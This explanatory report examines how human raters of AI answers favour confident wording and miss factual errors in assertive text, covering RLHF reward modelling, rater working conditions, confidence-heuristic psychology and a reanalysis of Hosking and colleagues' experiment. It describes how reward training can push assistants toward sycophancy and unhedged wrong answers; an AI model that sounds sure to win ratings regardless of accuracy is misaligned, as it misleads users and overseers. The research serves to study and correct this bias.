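# Confidence and assertiveness bias in human ratings of AI answers

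## How ratings of AI answers are collected and used in training

Preference annotation means comparing or scoring answers written by AI systems. Developers use the results to evaluate and train those systems. Annotators tend to trust confident wording, mark down hedged answers and overlook factual errors in assertive text, meaning text that presents its claims confidently, whether or not they are true. This tendency affects more than individual ratings because developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, and then train the assistant to score well with it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

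### One question, from two answers to a trained assistant

Suppose a developer has a language model answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" twice. One answer says Canberra and the other says Sydney, and a rater who sees both picks Canberra. The developer stores the question, both answers and which answer the rater chose, and does the same for thousands of other questions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline that developers still follow in outline. A team at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairwise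 comparisons per prompt. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Finally, the assistant answered some 31,000 further prompts, and the training algorithm shifted it towards answers with high scores. The reward model scored these answers without any human reading them, so any pattern that helped predict the raters' choices, including a preference for a certain tone, could pass into the assistant.

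The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With rewards of 2 for Canberra and 1 for Sydney, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose Canberra. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing because the prediction depends only on the gap between them. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose Canberra and 1.31 if the rater chose Sydney, so repeated choices of Sydney move the two rewards closer together or reverse their order.

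The gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that a reward model trained on rankings gives no good signal of how much more correct the better answer is. For example, the fitted gap is about 2.9 whether 95 raters in 100 mildly prefer the firmer of two phrasings of the same fact or 95 in 100 reject a dangerous falsehood.

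A small demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows that truth and phrasing can both affect the single score a reward model gives an answer. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", a reward model built on the language model Qwen3-32B gave the highest final score to the bare answer "Rome". Starting the answer with "It is" lowered the score until the word "Rome" appeared. Adding a false claim, such as calling Rome the City of Love, also lowered the score.

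For the last step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the assistant under training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model from which training starts. The first term favours high reward. The second penalises the assistant for moving away from the starting model's distribution of answers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger $\beta$ weakens this penalty, which can turn a modest bias in the rewards into a larger one in the assistant's behaviour.

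### What raters fill in

Raters usually produce training data by comparing two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales, which run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and record only which answer won. In a long conversation, they normally collect a preference on the final turn only. Some applications also ask users to choose between two answers or to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and whether those clicks are used in training depends on the company.

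Such choices are noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare answers on a five-point scale, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Because the "slightly better" judgements were especially unstable, the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing their models. Random errors alone would do limited harm because they cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a bias that most raters share does not.

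For an overall score, a rater gives each answer one number. Ouyang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, mainly for evaluation. Raters can also mark errors by answering yes or no to a question such as whether the answer contains a hallucination, meaning made-up information. OpenAI's contractors answered that question too, but the reward model was trained on their rankings. Rankings don't include the raters' reasons, and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the others shown, all of which may be wrong.

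Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested both non-comparative formats in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another marked the same answers for ten types of error. One of the ten was factuality, which covers claims that are false about the world, whatever the request said. The researchers used separate groups because checking for the listed errors changed people's overall scores, which then tracked those errors more closely.

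### Who the raters are, and what they can check

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them on how well they flagged sensitive speech, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, how they answered delicate prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. Fact-checking was not a separate criterion. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

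Since then the workforce has grown and become more professional, though most figures for its size are estimates. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate of up to 12,000 contract workers for Google alone, spread over seven to ten firms. Other projects hire raters through data-labelling platforms. The dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) came from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers told them to follow their own opinion and no outside rubric, so a rater who favoured a firm tone was following the instructions.

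Raters often have little time to check answers. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for every error type, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, including searches, and that a pair needing only overall scores took about half as long. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's interview with a rater for Google's Gemini whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words each. Some workers rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had as little as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.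 Under Google's guidelines, they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" in some cases.

How much these ratings affect a model's training is in dispute. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google's reply that such ratings help measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The conditions in the Google cases therefore show what raters can plausibly verify, but are weaker evidence about any particular reward model.

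Some projects give raters outside help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, annotators could use search engines and leading language models under strict guidelines. The team prioritized questions with objective answers and discarded pairs when the annotator could not choose between the answers. Schulman also argued in 2023 that even a careful rater may lack the information needed to verify a claim, and that human approval rests on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

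### Wording, calibration and the ranking an informed judge would give

The same fact can come in several kinds of wording, and studies of the bias depend on telling them apart.

| Wording | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Neither a hedge nor a strengthener | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| Assertive | A strengthener, or a generally confident tone | "The capital of Australia is definitely Canberra." |
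| Hedged | A signal of doubt | "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| Vague | A claim too loose to be of much use | "The capital of Australia is a city in the south-east." |
| Fluent | Smooth, easy prose, whatever the confidence | "Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne, is Australia's capital." |

When asked to name a city, a hedged answer names one but expresses doubt, while a vague answer expresses no doubt but doesn't name one. Confident, hedged and vague answers can all be fluent. Experiments also differ in what they vary. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers through hidden instructions to the model, and their rating form asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, which covers much more than the use of the word "definitely".

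Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims are right. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker makes with 80% confidence are true. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports poor calibration in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The system's accuracy rose with its confidence but was generally lower than that confidence, and many wrong answers came with confidence above 0.8. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.318, or about 32 percentage points.

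Wording is a cruder signal than a number. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) sorted models' answers into assertive, qualified and hedged, and 75.3% of the wrong ones had no hedge, most of them falling in the middle category. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A hedge therefore does carry some information, and a rater who knows nothing about the subject is not being foolish in trusting a hedged answer somewhat less. The test for bias needs a judge who does know the answer. Such a judge, with no taste for any particular tone, should rank four answers to the Australian question like this:

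1. "It's Canberra." (correct and direct)
2. "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain." (correct but hedged)
3. "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not certain." (wrong but hedged)
4. "It's Sydney." (wrong and direct)

A hedge makes a true answer slightly less useful and a false one less harmful, since it prompts the reader to check. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule on the same principle, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and a negative score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which beats the zero for "I don't know" only when $p$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. With $k = 3$, an assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

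The ranking penalizes honest doubt by putting a lucky direct guess above a correct hedged answer, but it also puts a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. Over many questions the two effects can balance. Suppose a direct correct answer scores 3 points, a hedged correct answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a direct wrong answer 0. An assistant that is right less than half the time then does better by hedging, and one that is right more than half the time does better by being direct. But this works only if raters notice the wrong answers. If they miss half of all errors and score those answers as correct, being direct scores higher on average at any accuracy above zero, which removes the incentive to admit doubt.

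### Three claims that often run together

Writers on confidence bias often move between three different claims. One is that raters like a confident tone for its own sake. Testing this requires changing only the wording while keeping the content fixed, because a correlation is not enough to show it. Hosking and colleagues found that more assertive answers got higher scores, but noted that good answers may simply seem more assertive to people.

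Raters may also fail to notice errors when the text sounds sure. Hosking and his co-authors checked a subset of the answers themselves and compared the error rate they found with the rate that raters reported. The gap between the two, called under-detection, was wider for assertive answers. Raters can miss errors this way even if they have no preference for a confident tone.

The remaining claim is that raters notice errors but give them too little weight. Support for it usually comes from regressing overall scores on error marks. In Hosking and colleagues' regression, a refusal to answer lowered scores far more than a factual error did. But different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so the low weight on factuality may only mean that the scorers didn't notice the errors. Scores matched errors more closely among people who had been through the checklist, which suggests that unnoticed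 errors explain some of the low weight.

Raters may also give truthfulness low weight because their instructions tell them to. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling training data, and reversed the order for the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the first instruction and picked a helpful answer despite knowing it contained a mistake was not showing bias, but the reward model learned from that choice in the same way as from any other.

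## Why people believe confident speakers

Listeners who can't check a claim may judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. This is often sensible, because well-informed people usually do sound surer. It misleads listeners when a speaker sounds surer than the facts allow and they never find out.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Thomas and McFadyen introduced this rule of thumb, the confidence heuristic, in a 1995 theoretical paper. Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) that it assumes speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and listeners find more confident messages more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that, under these assumptions, two people who want the same outcome but know different things can settle on the best joint choice, even if neither can explain what they know. For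 example, if one friend has heard good reports of a restaurant and the other has heard nothing, the second does well to follow the first's firm preference.

The proof applies only when the speaker and listener share interests. A used-car dealer who confidently promises five more years of driving shouldn't persuade anybody, since he gains from the sale whether or not the promise is true. An AI system earns no commission, but its wording often violates the assumption that more confident speakers are better informed. *Wrong with Confidence* reports many errors that were stated without hedging.

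Pulford and colleagues ran experiments on how knowledge affects confidence and how confidence affects persuasion. In the first, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a culprit out of nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a good police-style likeness of the culprit and the other had a poor one. They could talk for two minutes but not show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. In a pilot study, people who worked alone from the poor likenesses chose the culprit 7% of the time. Students with the same likenesses chose the culprit 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

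The effect was larger in a second experiment, where students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, a task in which it is hard to give reasons. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other partner on 8%. A third experiment found no significant difference between pairs who talked face to face and pairs who typed messages from separate rooms, though the researchers had expected typing to work less well. Confidence can therefore persuade without a voice or a face. Students who more often suggested an answer first were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak. A rater who reads an AI answer before looking anything up gets the AI's suggestion first.

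How much confidence mattered by itself is less clear. Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence, which changed both how sure people felt and what they could say. The payments also gave a badly informed student a reason to agree, even on the wrong answer.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, came closer to isolating the effect of confidence. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. When the first gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, for example, the second gave it 80%. Both predicted the same direction for every stock, and both were right on 18 of the 24. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study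 finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also thought this adviser knew more and had been right more often.

Price and Stone acknowledged another possible explanation, that extreme forecasts are easier to tell apart. If the cautious adviser always said 75% and the bold one always said 90%, the bold adviser would be closer to the truth on 18 stocks and further from it on six. The cautious adviser would still have the lower average squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, at 0.19 against 0.21. But a student who compared the two stock by stock would pick the bold adviser without treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

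Confidence may sway careful thinkers too. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. In contrast, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, but this difference disappeared when the situation seemed to allow certainty. Many questions that people ask an AI assistant have a definite answer, so choosing reflective raters may not help much with them.

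### When errors come to light

A speaker can sound sure of a false claim as easily as a true one. Economists call such expressions of confidence cheap talk, and a sensible listener should discount them. People do discount them once they learn that the speaker was wrong.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested how a witness's confidence affects credibility in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). Students who saw no error found the sure witness more credible, while those who saw the error found the uncertain witness more credible.

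In a second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the other. The confident witness's mistake wasn't about the accident, so participants apparently used it to judge how far to trust that witness's other confident claims. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue from two further experiments that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they get evidence against it.

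Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, added a reward for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Better estimates raised their chance of winning $100. After making a first estimate, participants saw which ten-pound band an adviser had chosen and how confident the adviser was, and could then revise. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

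Among accurate advisers, the confident ones got an average credibility rating of 4.00 and the unconfident ones 3.67. Among inaccurate advisers, the unconfident ones were rated higher, at 2.84 compared with 2.23 for the confident ones. Confidence had no significant effect on how far participants moved towards the advice. They moved 84% of the way when the adviser had been accurate and 54% when the adviser had been inaccurate.

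### What a check costs

A rater who approves a false answer usually hears nothing more about it. The second experiment by Sah and colleagues, with 377 participants and five photographs, comes closer to that situation. Some participants got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and a third group could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, when they could win at most two tickets on each. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 1 means they adopted it completely.

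| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the first is not. So a modest price for checking was enough to restore the influence of confidence. Participants without feedback rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible than participants with free feedback did, but followed their advice just as closely. Asking raters how much they trust an answer may therefore understate how much its tone influences them.

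Confidence also discouraged checking. Out of five chances, participants bought feedback on a confident adviser 0.63 times on average and on an unconfident one 1.58 times. The adviser's accuracy did not affect how often they bought it. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who did, confidence made no difference to persuasiveness, although buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways.

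It was reasonable for participants to buy little feedback. It cost half the maximum they could earn on a photograph, and it arrived only after their final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs.

Annotators make a similar trade with their time. They notice the tone of an answer simply by reading it, but checking a fact takes a search. Consider the £0.60 that Hosking and colleagues paid for checking a pair of answers. A worker who takes three minutes per pair earns £12 an hour, and one who spends two more minutes looking something up earns £7.20. Missing an error may cost the worker very little. Suppose the developer audits one item in ten and withholds the £0.60 whenever an audit turns up a missed error. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, skipping the search costs the worker an average of

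$$0.30 \times 0.10 \times 60\text{p} = 1.8\text{p}$$

while the search costs 40p of working time. If a confident tone lowers the worker's guess at the chance of error to 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.6p. On these invented numbers it never pays to search, and a confident tone weakens an already weak reason to do so. A strict time limit, like the one the Gemini rater described, puts similar pressure on people who earn by the hour.

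This explanation fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters missed errors in assertive answers, but it is still an inference. Sah and colleagues varied the price of feedback for students, and an annotator's wage may work differently. A conscientious rater may check facts even when doing so loses them money.

### Text that reads easily

People also tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Clear print and having seen a statement before can both increase fluency, and people then tend to judge the statement truer, even though neither is evidence that it is true.

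Fluency and confidence can vary separately. "I rather think it's Canberra" is easy to read but hedged, while a tangled paragraph of jargon that ends in "certainly" is hard to read but confident. Adding a hedge to a smooth sentence lowers its confidence but may leave most of its fluency. Readers who use the confidence heuristic infer how much a speaker knows, whereas fluency can make a claim seem true to readers who never think about the speaker. In preference annotation, when two answers are equally fluent, fluency gives a rater no reason to prefer either, but both may still seem true, which could help an error in one of them go unnoticed.

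Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with a short explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Fluency probably doesn't explain this effect, because longer text usually takes more effort to read. Participants may have taken length as another sign of knowledge, or simply seen more apparent reasons to believe the answer.

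### How people respond to expressed doubt

People can prefer confident advisers without disliking every expression of doubt. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants rated advisers who were "not sure" below confident ones. They did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice expressed uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes an exception in that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

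The same researchers then measured whether people act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, mostly about predicting sports results. Participants made their own forecast, saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most studies chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people followed the forecast with the interval more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a forecaster who claims to know exactly what will happen may seem less credible, and that people may abandon their own guess when it falls outside the interval.

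Both sets of studies concern events that nobody can know in advance. A forecaster who gives a range for a football score shows an understanding of the game, but a speaker who is unsure of the capital of Australia seems not to have learned it. Developers can't assume that people will welcome hedges on factual questions as much as they welcome ranges in forecasts.

Steyvers and colleagues studied how people judge AI answers to factual questions. In their second set of experiments, they varied the length of the explanations and whether the opening words expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. When the wording matched the probability that the model assigned to its answer, participants estimated more accurately how likely the answer was to be correct and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.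 Doubt expressed at the end of an explanation could have a different effect, since people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end (the peak–end rule).

How a system displays uncertainty may matter less than whether its wording expresses doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with displays that showed uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations, or for the output as a whole. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference among the four conditions. However, participants who saw token-level uncertainty agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw relation-level uncertainty. In every condition, participants had more confidence in correct answers than in incorrect ones,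 so they weren't just accepting whatever they read.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges on medical questions, where mistakes could do harm. They asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and all participants could use other sources. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The first-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Similarly, people in the reliance game of *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) seldom relied on answers that opened with such phrases. The first-person hedges also made participants' own answers more accurate. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker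 effects that were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the accuracy gain didn't come from hedges marking the wrong ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that hedges made participants less likely to accept the system's mistakes, though they still accepted some. Distrust is unusually useful when a system is wrong half the time. With a much more accurate system, hedging right and wrong answers alike could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants which version they preferred, but if raters choose the answer they trust more, they could vote against the wording that helped these participants answer correctly.

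## Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported when annotating AI answers with the errors the researchers found themselves. In ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The proportion was below a tenth in assertive answers and above a half in hesitant ones. Each comparison rests on about 50 or 60 checked answers, so the pattern is much better supported than its exact size.

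### How the experiments worked

Both of the study's experiments used the same three writing tasks. Models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from Amazon titles and specifications, and answered WikiHow questions such as how to make sloe gin.

The first experiment used four models: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Command, Cohere's commercial model. The researchers added the human-written reference text that came with each task, for a total of 900 texts. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval records on the crowdwork site Prolific and showed them two texts at a time.

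For the second experiment, the researchers dropped the reference texts and added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They also put a hidden instruction before the prompt. For hesitant answers, they told the model to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", like someone who doesn't know the subject. For assertive answers, they told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". They used two more instructions to vary the complexity of the language, asking for either short words fit for a child or an expert's technical terms. A baseline set had no added instruction.

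This produced 1,500 answers. Besides the groups that scored the answers and marked their errors, a third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Their ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended, although assertiveness and complexity overlapped. For instance, people rated simply worded answers as less assertive.

Telling a model to sound unsure can change the errors it makes as well as its tone, so the raters' marks alone could not show whether they had missed errors. The researchers checked 300 answers for every type of error and used the results to estimate the true error rates.

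### Errors reported and errors found

The table compares the percentage of answers that raters marked as wrong with the percentage that the researchers marked as wrong. "Share" is the raters' percentage divided by the researchers'. An inconsistency is a claim that misrepresents the request, such as a misstated number in a summary of an article. The figures exclude answers that refused the request.

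| Answers | Factual errors: raters | Researchers | Share | Inconsistencies: raters | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

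Raters marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in baseline ones, although the researchers found slightly more in the assertive ones. Raters under-detected errors by about 16 percentage points in baseline answers, 22 in assertive answers and 5 in hesitant ones. Complexity made little difference to the share of factual errors that raters reported, so technical vocabulary does not seem to hide errors the way a confident tone may.

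The inconsistency figures follow the same pattern, even though raters can find an inconsistency by comparing the answer with the prompt, without looking anything up. The effort of checking facts may explain why raters miss factual errors, but it can't be the whole reason they miss more errors in assertive text. Repetition is even easier to see, yet the researchers found it in 10.5% of assertive answers and raters in only 1.2%, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% at baseline. Raters also missed most of the repetition in complex answers, so a confident tone is not the only thing that can distract a reader.

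### Why the share is not a detection rate

The table compares two overall rates and doesn't track individual errors, so it doesn't show that raters catch 9% of the factual errors in assertive text. Suppose the researchers find 20 wrong answers in 100 and the raters mark four answers as wrong. The raters have caught a fifth of the errors if all four are wrong, but only a tenth if two of them are correct.

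False marks are common in this kind of work. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 of its crowdworkers' error marks and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying task.

False marks matter most for hesitant answers, because a rater who reads "I'm not sure" may mark an error that doesn't exist. Raters marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in baseline ones, while the researchers found fewer, so some of the extra marks may have been unfounded. The hesitant tone may have made raters more willing to call an answer wrong without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The published rates aren't enough to tell whether raters became better at spotting errors or only more willing to mark them.

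The way the researchers combined marks also affects the share. In the first experiment, about four people marked each text, and the researchers recorded the majority verdict, or the average if the vote was tied. They describe the second setup as similar. If each of four raters independently spots a given error with probability $p$, and a tie counts as half an error, the expected record is

$$p^4 + 4p^3(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6p^2(1-p)^2 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

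If each rater spots 30% of errors, the group's vote records 22% of them. Ignoring false marks, the recorded shares of 9%, 21% and 57% imply that individual raters spot about 18%, 30% and 55%. The vote therefore exaggerates how much worse a single rater does on assertive text. Whether training data has the same exaggeration depends on the developer, since some collect several judgements per pair and others only one.

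### How far to trust the result

The 300 checked answers cover five conditions, with at most about 60 answers in each. The published percentages are consistent with 12 factual errors among 59 baseline answers, 14 among 57 assertive ones and 6 among 48 hesitant ones, so the apparent rise from baseline to assertive answers is a difference of only two errors.

Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 15% to 37% for assertive answers and from 6% to 25% for hesitant ones. If we treat the raters' own rates as exact, they reported at most about 15% of the factual errors in assertive answers and at least 29% of those in hesitant answers, so the difference between those two conditions holds. The difference between assertive and baseline answers is less certain, because the share reported in baseline answers could be anywhere from about 13%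 to 36%.

Hosking and colleagues checked the answers for errors themselves, and they could hardly have avoided knowing which answers were meant to be assertive, since the tone is clear from the text. A researcher who expects assertive text to hide errors may look harder for them there. They call their own marks a useful estimate but concede that these are not strictly unbiased. The raters also found it difficult to check facts. In the first experiment, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 on refusals.

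Hesitant answers differed from the others in content as well as tone. The instruction to sound uncertain raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main results because raters found them hard to interpret. They report that including refusals doesn't significantly change the conclusions. But models may refuse the questions they would have got wrong, which would make the remaining questions easier.

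The remaining hesitant answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. Length may have affected the raters directly, since elsewhere in the data they marked more factual errors in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones. Telling a model to act unfamiliar with a topic can also change what it writes about. When told to be uncertain about sloe gin, one Command model wrote that it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

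Changing only the words that signal certainty would avoid most of these problems. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes such a design for step-by-step explanations. It assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error, and swapped in markers such as "perhaps" or "definitely". It also checked that the swaps had not altered features such as length. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varies confidence and the amount of detail separately, but it measures how far people change their beliefs, not which errors they mark.

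Hosking and colleagues also sorted answers by how assertive people had rated them, which provides a check on their method. Raters marked fewer errors in the more assertive answers, with or without a hidden instruction. This makes it less likely that the instructions alone produced the result, but it doesn't rule out that better answers sound more assertive and actually contain fewer errors.

### Newer models and later studies

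All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but they still state many of their mistakes without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, ranking answers by how much they hedged separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater who relied on tone to find errors would do little better than guessing. The remaining errors may be harder to spot than those of 2023, so it's unclear whether raters today are better or worse at catching errors.

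No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to replicate the experiment directly. Several later studies confirm that annotators miss errors, but they did not test the effect of tone. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked a dataset of summaries by having a language model suggest errors the original annotators may have missed and asking people to judge the suggestions. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their sources, 128 turned out to contain inconsistencies. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports the same problem with medical text, where first-pass annotators missed major and minor factual errors that adjudicators later confirmed, although adjudication did not always end in agreement.

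The closest recent evidence on tone comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In its puzzle, one partner tells another where to place pieces, and 210 participants judged whether the second partner had made the right move. Most could not see the board and relied on the second partner's messages. The table shows how often participants accepted a wrong move.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted |
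|---|---|
| Generic message | 78.3% |
| More detailed message | 57.1% |
| Hedged message | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 30.1% |

Participants who read hedged messages also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones, so the hedges didn't just make them more suspicious of every move. But when the researchers added hedges only above a fixed threshold of measured uncertainty, participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and showed no similar gain in telling right moves from wrong ones. Judging a puzzle move is also a single yes-or-no decision, whereas an annotator must find an unknown number of errors in a page of prose.

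### Missed errors and overall scores

Developers mostly train on overall judgements, so it matters how much an error lowers an answer's overall rating when raters aren't asked about errors. Hosking and colleagues estimated this with a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, on data from their first experiment. Six of the ten error types kept a weight. Inconsistencies and factual errors both lowered the rating far less than a refusal did. Harmful content and bad grammar dropped out, but they occurred in under 1% of texts, so the data could hardly show their effect. Leaving out each error type in turn changed the other weights only slightly.

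Different people scored the answers and marked the errors, so unreliable marks could make the penalty for factual errors look smaller than it is. Suppose 20 answers in 100 are wrong and each wrong answer loses one point. If raters mark four answers as wrong and all four are, the marked answers score 0.83 points below the others on average, which is close to the true penalty. If only two of the four are wrong, the difference falls to 0.31. False marks therefore distort the regression much more than missed errors do. Refusals are easy to recognise, which may partly explain their large weight.

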